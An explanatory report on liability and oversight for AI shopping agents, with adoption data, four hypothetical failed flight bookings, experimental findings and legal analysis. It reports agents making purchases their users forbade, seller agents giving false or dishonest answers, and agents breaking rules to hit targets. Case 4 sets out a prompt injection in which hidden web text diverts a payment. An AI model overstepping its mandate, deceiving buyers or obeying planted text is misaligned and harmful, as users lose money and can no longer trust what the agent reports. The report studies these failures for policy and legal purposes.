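# Liability, human oversight and appeals for AI agents that buy and sell

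## How AI agents buy and sell, and who is involved

An AI agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. It searches the web, reads pages, fills in forms and exchanges messages until it has finished the task. A market agent is an AI agent that can also commit its user to a purchase, sale or payment. The user, whom lawyers would call the principal, is a person or a firm. An agentic market is a market in which market agents search, negotiate, buy or sell.

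The main attraction of using AI agents to buy and sell is lower cost. Buying carefully means learning prices, comparing offers, settling terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do these tasks at very low marginal cost. They expect the first gains where people already hire an intermediary or where comparing offers takes a lot of work. Their examples range from house buying to procurement between businesses.

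Sellers have agents too. An airline may put one on its website to answer questions about fares, and a wholesaler may let one quote prices to shops. A business that uses an AI agent in its own dealings with customers or suppliers is a deployer. A manufacturer whose purchasing department lets an agent order parts is therefore both a user and a deployer, although most public discussion of users is about consumers.

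When a purchase involving several companies goes wrong, it is often unclear who was at fault, who owes an explanation, who pays and who has to keep the problem from happening again.

### One purchase from start to finish

Take a traveller who types: "book return flights to Lisbon, 5 to 12 June, at most $600, nothing non-refundable without asking me".

The agent provider is the company that built the agent and offers it to the traveller. Meta provides an agent called Muse, and OpenAI provides a family of agents it calls dots. The model developer is the company that trained the language model the agent uses, and it may be a different company from the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models. Other providers adapt another company's model to particular uses, and Shahidi and colleagues give Decagon, Harvey and Sierra as examples.

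The traveller's sentence becomes the agent's mandate, meaning the recorded instructions and limits within which it may act. This mandate contains a destination, two dates, a maximum price and one condition under which the agent must check with the traveller. It doesn't mention the number of stops, the departure time, luggage or the length of layovers, and hardly anyone would write all that down. Shahidi and colleagues write that an agent may miss what its user wanted either because the user could not state it fully or consistently, or because the agent misread what the user did state. They add that an agent has to learn when to act alone and when to defer to its user. The last clause of the Lisbon instruction is a crude attempt to settle that in advance for one kind of fare.

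The agent then searches for flights. A language model does not contain today's fares, so the agent uses tools such as a browser, a flight-search service and perhaps the traveller's calendar. Each tool comes from a tool provider, and the traveller has probably never heard of most of these providers. The agent may also visit a marketplace, a site that lists offers from many sellers and sets their order. For flights, this is usually an online travel agency. The agent also reads whatever else the search turns up, including blogs and customer reviews whose writers have no contract with anyone in the transaction.

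The traveller's agent may then negotiate. Much consumer shopping leaves no room for this, because the seller posts a fixed price, as an airline may do with a fare. But the airline may have its own agent, the seller's agent, which explains the conditions of a fare and may make a counteroffer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complex, hypothetical case in which two personal agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Both bargain with a third agent that handles the booking, and one gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on its own user's other errands. Even a simple exchange of messages about terms between two agents raises a difficulty, because the traveller's agent must either check what the airline's agent tells it or rely on it without checking.

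Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of live figures from a company that screens online orders for fraud, divides agents by how they check out. Some use the store's ordinary pages, as a person would. Others use a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the store hands its checkout to the agent directly. Muse and xAI's Grok use store pages, while ChatGPT and Google use protocols their own companies made. In the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through store pages, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. Muse, which now places about half of the agent orders Forter sees, arrived between those weeks. A store that receives an order through its ordinary pages may not know that software placed it, unless the agent signs its requests with a digital proof of identity. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare both offer methods for doing this.

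Some sellers do not accept AI agents. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned them from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, as CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The Lisbon traveller therefore needs an airline that accepts agents. Walmart, by contrast, lets customers use Muse to find its Black Friday deals through a gateway Walmart runs for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

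Payment involves another group of companies. The airline's payment provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, takes the card details and passes them to the seller's bank. That bank sends a request over the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the traveller's card, which approves or declines it, normally within seconds. The money moves afterwards, from the issuing bank through the network to the seller's bank. American Express often fills several of these roles, since it both runs a network and issues cards. Fraud-screening firms such as Forter also assess the order, and an automated buyer can look to them very much like a script run by a thief.

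All of these firms built their systems around a human buyer. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes the assumption that a person decides, at the moment of payment, that this is what they want. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, is writing opinion, but the description seems right on this point. A card network can establish that a payment had permission, but that doesn't establish whether the purchase was a sensible interpretation of a user's request about Lisbon.

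The last step is delivery. The airline issues a ticket within minutes, but the traveller doesn't get what they paid for until they fly, perhaps months later. Mistakes in a travel booking can therefore go unnoticed long after everyone has received their money.

### How much agents buy in late 2026

As late as June 2026, much of this barely worked. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported an industry panel's view that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. The panellists blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that blocked outside agents. One of them thought OpenAI had mishandled its first attempt, Instant Checkout, which let customers buy inside a chat. The company had by then pulled back from the feature. There was also no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds or returns.

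Orders placed by AI agents jumped after Meta introduced Muse in September. Forter put agent orders during Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. These figures cover only orders that an agent completed itself, a much narrower measure than visits or sales in which AI played some part.

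The multiple of 197 is hard to interpret without the base, though, which was tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites figures Stripe gave the *New York Times* showing $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days of 2025 were $40 billion, so agents made up about one dollar in two thousand. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, $20 million would be around 90,000 orders, but this is only a rough guess because the two companies see different merchants. Stripe's head of economic research called it "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back.

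Far more people use AI to look for products than to buy them. Adobe reported in *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) that AI traffic to American retail sites had risen 91% in a year, but people may do all the buying themselves once they reach the site. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

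The orders that agents do place are fairly large. Forter puts the average at $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Agents' travel orders averaged $509 over the three months to the end of November, so a $600 trip to Lisbon is close to ordinary.

OpenAI made its second attempt on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. People store a card in the wallet a single time. Whenever the agent is ready to buy something, they see what it has chosen, what it costs and which card will pay, and they approve with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token, which *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*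 (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The purchase is charged to the real card, but neither the agent nor the seller sees its number. The token works with stores' existing checkouts, although a store's fraud filter may still reject the order.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but at first only Pro subscribers in the United States can use Wallet, and only through dots. OpenAI takes no cut of the purchases for now, whereas Meta gives its Muse agent away and is counting on transaction fees to cover the cost of running it.

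The approval step is the part most likely to change. Wagman, an entrepreneur, says that an agent which needs permission for every purchase is merely "a faster checkout button", and predicts that this safeguard will not last. According to Constantin, OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, setting limits on spending, categories or time periods instead of approving each one.

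### Four bookings that go wrong

The Lisbon instruction already belongs to that later stage. The traveller told the agent to ask before buying a non-refundable fare, which implies that it may buy a refundable one without asking. This example therefore assumes that the agent can pay on its own within its mandate and that the airline accepts agents.

**Case 1, the short connection.** The agent buys a refundable return fare under $600 on the right dates. The outward journey leaves too little time to change planes, and the traveller misses the second flight. The agent obeyed every limit in the mandate, which did not mention connections.

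In **Case 2 (the forbidden fare)**, the agent buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, which the traveller's instruction explicitly forbade. The ticket matches the city, dates and price the traveller wanted, and the connection is comfortable.

**Case 3, the false answer.** Before buying, the traveller's agent asks the airline's agent whether a fare is refundable. The airline's agent wrongly replies that it is, and the traveller's agent relies on this and pays. The purchase would have been within the mandate if the reply had been true. The airline chose to provide this agent to its customers, but another company may well have built it, using a model from a third company.

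**Case 4, the planted text.** While comparing fares, the agent opens a web page where someone has hidden a message telling AI agents to buy a voucher. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of web pages as text, so it can mistake a sentence on a page for a command it should follow. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. The agent pays a stranger $600 for the voucher, and the traveller still has no flights. Because $600 is exactly the limit the traveller set, a check on the amount alone would have let the payment through.

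## Finding which kind of responsibility is missing

The four Lisbon bookings are imaginary, but researchers have watched agents make much the same mistakes in experiments. Some of those failures happened because of a company that could have foreseen them. In others, the user lost money even though everyone involved did roughly what they were supposed to do.

### How market agents fail

In Cases 1 and 2 the agent does more than the traveller would have allowed. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied this problem in *Preference Is Not Permission* with fifteen people and sixteen language models. Acting as the shopper, each person read about possible purchases of clothing or hotel rooms and chose whether the agent should leave the item alone, ask first or buy it. The models then faced the same purchases and were told that the user did not want unnecessary interruptions. Where a person had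 not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway in 39% to 87% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 51%.

Adding a short list of the person's own rules, such as asking first when an item is non-returnable, brought GPT-5.5 down to 17% and the whole group to between 11% and 48%. The models were much better with price limits, and almost never bought an item that cost 20% more than the user's stated maximum. But they held back from non-refundable hotel rooms 81% of the time under cautious instructions and only 10% under permissive ones. For the Lisbon traveller, this suggests that the $600 cap would probably hold, and that the clause about non-refundable fares would help but would not be reliable.

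The fifteen people were role-playing, and they often disagreed. Even when everything about a purchase was favourable, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically. Whether an agent has overstepped depends partly on whose money it is spending, so no single default will suit everyone.

Agents also miss requirements when a request has many parts. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill a basket within a budget and use coupons. The best model, GPT-5.5 (Think), scored above 83% on two main groups of checks but failed nearly 40% of the tasks, because missing one requirement was enough to fail a task.

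An agent can also cost its user money while following every instruction. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a dollar budget and was told to keep it secret. In the other half, it had only a description of the shopper, such as a consultant who flies a lot and wants something dependable. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most that the shopper would pay. A difference of $100 between two shoppers changed the estimate by about $21 when the agent had a secret budget, and by the full $100 when it had a description.

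Deleting every mention of the shopper's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts barely helped hide the shopper's maximum price, because a seller could still estimate it from the agent's questions and hesitations. The researchers had assigned the maximum prices to imaginary shoppers, and they measured what a seller could infer, not what it would charge. But if an airline used such an estimate to raise a fare, it would be hard to identify anything the traveller's own agent did wrong.

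People may not notice this kind of loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with no human approving any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

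Several of the best-known results come from models that are now well out of date, so their scores are history:

- Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, set nine models to bargain with each other over cars, electronics and houses. The worst of them went over budget in almost 12% of cases. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid up to 2% more.
- Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shop page with eight products in random positions. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.
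- Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The customers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Planted instructions like the one in Case 4 often diverted every payment that GPT-4o made, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

Newer models may well no longer show these tendencies, but the choice of model, or even a routine update, can still change what people buy. The provider usually makes that choice, and the user may never hear of it.

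Sellers' agents can harm the people on the other side of the deal. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models jobs such as setting wages, managing investments and selling on a shopping platform, each with a target to meet and a rule to follow. The possible violations included advertising a price without the service fee. The models broke the rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. Even when nobody asked them to and they had only a target to pursue, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. In one test, two models broke a limit on risky investments more than 90% of the time when they had a target return to meet, but all eight kept to the limit when a user openly asked them to exceed it.

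*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) covers markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Agents running on GPT-5.1 were dishonest by default, and the buyers' agents did too little to punish them. An airline that told its agent only to sell more seats might therefore produce Case 3, even though nobody at the airline wanted the agent to lie.

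### One gap or several

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that harm has occurred but, in some respect, no one can properly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias set out the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the common view that people are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. This works well enough for an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies its behaviour, the operator follows the manual, and whoever departs from this answers for the result. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the things they do.

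Most market agents don't learn in quite this sense, because the model behind them stays the same between updates. But the argument still holds if individual purchases are unpredictable, and they are unpredictable enough when an agent acts on whatever it finds on the web.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that several different things can be missing:

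- **Culpability:** no one deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand what they and the system did, or give others their reasons.
- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot give citizens an account of its decisions.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design and use a system do not know their duties to prevent harm and serve shared goals, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

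Identifying which kind of responsibility is missing helps because each gap needs a different remedy. For example, a company can be clearly at fault and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

A slightly different division works better for buying and selling: blame, explanation, compensation and prevention. Blame concerns who was at fault. It is close to culpability, but punishment matters less when the loss is an air fare, and the law has its own tests of fault. Explanation concerns who must give reasons, and it combines the two kinds of accountability. A user who wants to know why an agent bought something usually has to ask a company, so the main question is whether that company has the answer. Rules for public purchasing should still keep the two kinds apart, because a city that buys school meals through an agent owes an account to its citizens as well as to its suppliers.

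Prevention is a narrower version of active responsibility. It means identifying the particular party that must change something to keep the harm from happening again, and it excludes the wider duty to serve society's goals.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not separately list compensation, or who makes good the loss. It needs its own place here because people can owe money without having done anything wrong, as when a shop refunds a faulty kettle it had no way of checking. Compensation is also what most users will ask for first, and a market can supply it while the other kinds of responsibility are missing. The traveller in Case 2 could get the fare back within a week without anyone finding out whether the provider was careless, explaining to the traveller why the agent ignored the instruction, or preventing the agent from doing the same to someone else.

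### The problem of many hands

Blame can also be hard to assign when no machine is involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), since software is usually the work of many people and often of several organisations.

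At least four companies contributed to Case 3, and each has a reasonable defence. The airline gave its agent the correct fare rules. The company that built the airline's agent tested it and found few errors. The model developer never offered its model as a source of fare advice. The provider of the traveller's agent designed it to rely on a seller's official answers, as most human customers would. Each company may have understood and controlled its own part perfectly well, whereas Matthias worried about acts that nobody could foresee or control.

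Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to divide responsibility by calculation. They define the causal contribution of a party *p* as

κ(*p*) = Pr(harm, as events happened) − Pr(harm, without *p*'s relevant decisions).

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Any share left over goes to institutions that had the power to close the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or a compensation scheme.

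As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a loss in Case 3 was 90% as events happened. It would have been 10% if the airline's agent had answered correctly, and 30% if the traveller's agent had checked the written fare rules. The contributions are then 0.8 for the airline's side and 0.6 for the traveller's provider. If both sides could foresee the problem and institutions take no share, the airline's side carries 57% of the responsibility and the traveller's provider 43%. Someone would still have to divide the 57% among the airline, the builder and the model developer.

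The method works poorly when two mistakes overlap. Suppose the travel site also listed the fare as refundable, and the traveller's agent would have bought based on either source alone. Correcting only the airline's answer or only the listing would not have changed the purchase. Both contributions are therefore zero, and the formula assigns neither company any blame for misleading the buyer. The formula also doesn't determine how much responsibility to leave for institutions in ordinary cases, so somebody has to choose the amount.

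Hu and colleagues accept that no one can observe κ directly and suggest estimating it from records and from replaying events with one part changed. Such estimates seem useful as evidence for an investigator, but they are far from enough to calculate blame.

In the extreme case, nobody is left to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach, and suggests that courts could seize an agent's funds in much the same way. This would provide compensation as long as the agent had money, but it would not explain why the agent caused the harm. The main shopping agents of late 2026 come from large companies that are easy to find,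 so this is a marginal problem for now.

### The case that there is no gap

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is mistaken. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Peter Königs makes a more limited argument in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), that believers in the gap have not made clear when it arises or why anyone should be concerned if it does.

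The experiments give the sceptics a good argument against Matthias. A provider can run a test like the one Shimizu and colleagues ran to learn how often its agent oversteps, even if it cannot predict a particular purchase. If the provider finds that its agent regularly buys things without permission, and releases it anyway without telling anyone, it has made an ordinary and blameworthy human decision.

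This argument fails when the provider has been careful. Even if the provider tested the agent, fixed what it could and warned users about the remaining errors, the agent might still buy a forbidden fare once in a thousand bookings. If selling such an agent was reasonable, nobody has done anything wrong, and the blame gap for that booking is real. The same was probably true of the leak Alavi and Nozari found, at least until people knew about it.

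Königs would ask why that matters, and for a $600 fare perhaps it matters little. A traveller who gets the money back, learns what happened and sees the provider fix the agent can do without someone to blame. John Danaher warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people may still want someone to punish and may pick a scapegoat, but this seems a much greater risk when a self-driving car kills someone than when an agent buys the wrong ticket.

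Tigard's flexible practices, however, work only if people have somewhere to direct their demands. The traveller in Case 3 might write to the airline, the agent provider and the travel site, and each might reply by naming another company. The traveller would still have no explanation, even if philosophers could show that someone was to blame.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people who could have taken precautions before an agent acted owe an explanation afterwards, whether or not they were careless. They call this strict moral answerability and place the duty on the principal, who sets the agent's rules, inspects what it did and then improves the rules. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence.

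The account suits a business that runs an agent every day, but it fits the Lisbon traveller poorly. The traveller typed one sentence and could take few other precautions, while the provider decided how the agent would handle anything that sentence left out. By the same reasoning, the provider should bear most of the duty to answer in a consumer purchase.

Most of the disagreement is about blame. Rules cannot make a company blameworthy if it was careful, and some honest investigations will find nobody at fault. Lawmakers and market operators can still decide who must explain what happened, who pays and who must fix the agent.

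### Diagnosing a failed purchase

The missing kind of responsibility can be found by taking the four dimensions one at a time and asking which person or company has the job and whether they are able to do it. Having one dimension in place does not mean the others are covered. For example, longer instructions do not replace prevention. In the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, personal rules reduced unauthorised purchases but did not end them. Alavi and Nozari's leak came from the way the agent shopped, and telling the agent not to reveal a budget would not have changed that.

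| Dimension | Sign that it is missing | What can supply it | What people often use, and why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blame** | Each company points to another, and nobody is in a position to check. | An investigation that can demand records from every company and ends with a finding on fault, even if the finding is that no one was careless. | A log of the agent's steps. It shows what happened, but not whether anyone should have acted differently. |
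| **Explanation** | The user receives a refund or a refusal, but no reason for the purchase. | A duty on one named company to give the specific reason, based on records from the time of the purchase. | Compensation. It makes good the loss and leaves the user no wiser about the cause. |
| **Compensation** | The user has lost money, and no one both owes it and can pay it. | A rule that names who pays, with insurance or other funds behind it. | A fine. The money normally goes to the state and not to the user. |
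| **Prevention** | The same mistake happens to other users, and no one has to change the agent. | A duty on whoever controls the faulty part to fix it and test the fix. | Longer instructions from the user. They can reduce errors, but they oblige no one to repair the agent. |

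## Fixing the agent's authority and deciding whose act a purchase is

Deciding who should bear the cost of a bad booking requires first deciding whose booking it was. In Case 2, the airline will treat the non-refundable ticket as the traveller's purchase, and the traveller will say they had forbidden it. Courts have long had rules for this dispute when the go-between is human, but those rules only partly fit software.

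### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the traveller had hired a human travel agent. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to buy a ticket if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wants the purchase. The agent has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the seller to reasonably believe that the agent may buy the ticket.

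A travel agent with orders never to buy non-refundable fares has no actual authority to buy one. But if the traveller has let the agent book every kind of fare with an airline for years and never told the airline about the new limit, the agent still has apparent authority. The traveller must then honour the ticket, and can claim the loss from the agent for ignoring the instruction. Without apparent authority, the traveller owes nothing and the airline has to pursue the agent. The traveller can also approve the purchase afterwards, for instance by taking the flight.

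These rules assume an agent that can accept duties and pay compensation for breaking them, and a program can do neither. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, buying through a market agent is more like mailing an order form than hiring a travel agent. The purchase is the user's act, but it is harder to say what happens when the software does something the user didn't want, because it makes little sense to say that an instrument exceeded its authority.

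The agent provider, unlike its software, is a legal person, so a court could treat the provider as the traveller's agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide, concludes that American payment statutes do not settle disputes between users and providers over authority. The result would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, which is almost the same as Case 1, an agent books a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any ticket had to be usable in practice, even though the instruction didn't say so. That seems a fair argument against the provider, but it is much weaker against the airline, which sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

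### What electronic-contract law adds

In the United States the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", although it gives the program no legal standing of its own. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. A program and an individual can also form one. The Lisbon traveller therefore can't get out of the contract for a ticket merely because no human looked at the order.

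Section 10 covers changes and errors in electronic messages:

- If both sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one side followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can undo it if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A contract can't remove this right.
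- In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' own contract apply.

The right to undo an error suits a shopper who types the wrong date, but not the traveller in Case 2, who typed the instruction correctly and whose software didn't follow it. Even if a court counted this as the traveller's error, a seller would argue that the confirmation page most shops display before payment was the chance to correct the order, although only a program processed that page.

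The United Nations body for trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have no agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Where it is unclear who that person is, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

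Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this rule. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

1. the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

In Case 2, the traveller might meet the first condition, but the airline saw only an ordinary order for an ordinary fare, so the ticket purchase would stand. The result is different in Case 4 if the voucher seller planted the hidden text, because that seller knew the traveller wasn't expecting to buy a voucher. If somebody else planted the text and the seller was innocent, the traveller would probably lose.

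The model law does not cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system. According to UNCITRAL's guide, users keep any claims they have against that company under other law.

European proposals give consumers more protection. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted its rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). They too treat the assistant as a tool whose actions normally count as the consumer's. But they limit this where the assistant departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect, which gives the traveller in Case 2 a much better argument. One speaker in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* worried that this is unfair to traders, who can't predict another person's software either. The objection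 has force, because the mistake was caused by the provider and not by the airline, which has held a seat for months.

Businesses can settle the matter in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". A framework contract might, for instance, allow automated orders of up to 5,000 bolts, while the buyer sets its own agent's limit at 1,000 and the agent orders 4,000.

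| Test for an unexpected outcome | Result for the 4,000 bolts |
|---|---|
| The action falls outside the limits in the contract | Expected, because the contract allows 5,000 |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected the action | Arguable, and past orders would matter |
| The action departs from the limits the user set under the contract | Unexpected, because the buyer set 1,000 |

The draft also offers a term that binds a buyer to such an order unless the buyer promptly gives notice rejecting it. That seems wise, since otherwise a buyer could wait to see whether the price of bolts rose or fell before deciding whether the order was a mistake.

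### Quoine and Moffatt

The best-known court decision on a mistake between machines is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut off its platform from outside prices, and most of the offers disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the program found too few offers. Meanwhile, Quoine's software calculated that two customers had too little security for their loans and began buying ether for them at any price. It bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

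Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had knowingly profited from the other side's mistake. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges in the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They reasoned that because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same inputs, its behaviour reflected what he had in mind. He had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing the trades.

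Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed that such a trader would at once have seen a fundamental error.

The majority's test suits a short program with a fixed price in it, but it works poorly for market agents. If the Lisbon agent found a $600 fare on sale for $6 and bought it, nobody would have chosen how it should respond to that price. The people who trained the model knew nothing about the traveller or the flight, and the traveller was asleep. Mance's test still works, because it depends on whether a reasonable traveller would have recognised $6 as an error. UNCITRAL's Article 8 is closer to his approach, since it depends on what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. This approach makes some deals less certain, because a fare of $350, for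 example, might be a mistake or a sale.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is about statements made by a seller's agent. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought full-price tickets, but the airline then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page containing that policy.

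Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot's answers accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but few are likely to accept Air Canada's argument.

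The tribunal in Moffatt's claim saw no reason why a customer should check one part of an airline's website against another. Case 3 is more complicated because a market agent can read the full fare rules in a few seconds, so an airline might argue that relying on its chatbot alone was unreasonable. A court could accept that argument and still reject the idea that the chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible for the chatbot's statements.

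### The website's permission

A user can authorise an agent to use a website, but the site's owner may not want it there. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon block them.

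On 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from accessing customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The customers had let the assistant into their accounts, but it also needed Amazon's permission, which it did not have.

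The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended that order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and cancelled it on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer, and the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court therefore had to decide which person was gaining access through the tool, and it decided that this was the user.

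This depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts the shop directly might get a different result. The court also feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. On 10 September it turned down Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

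The appeal left open whether a user's permission is enough, because the court decided who had gained access and did not need to decide whose permission counted. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, which Amazon has since tried to do. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint relying on contract law. It had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, with a notice telling customers that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they accepted.

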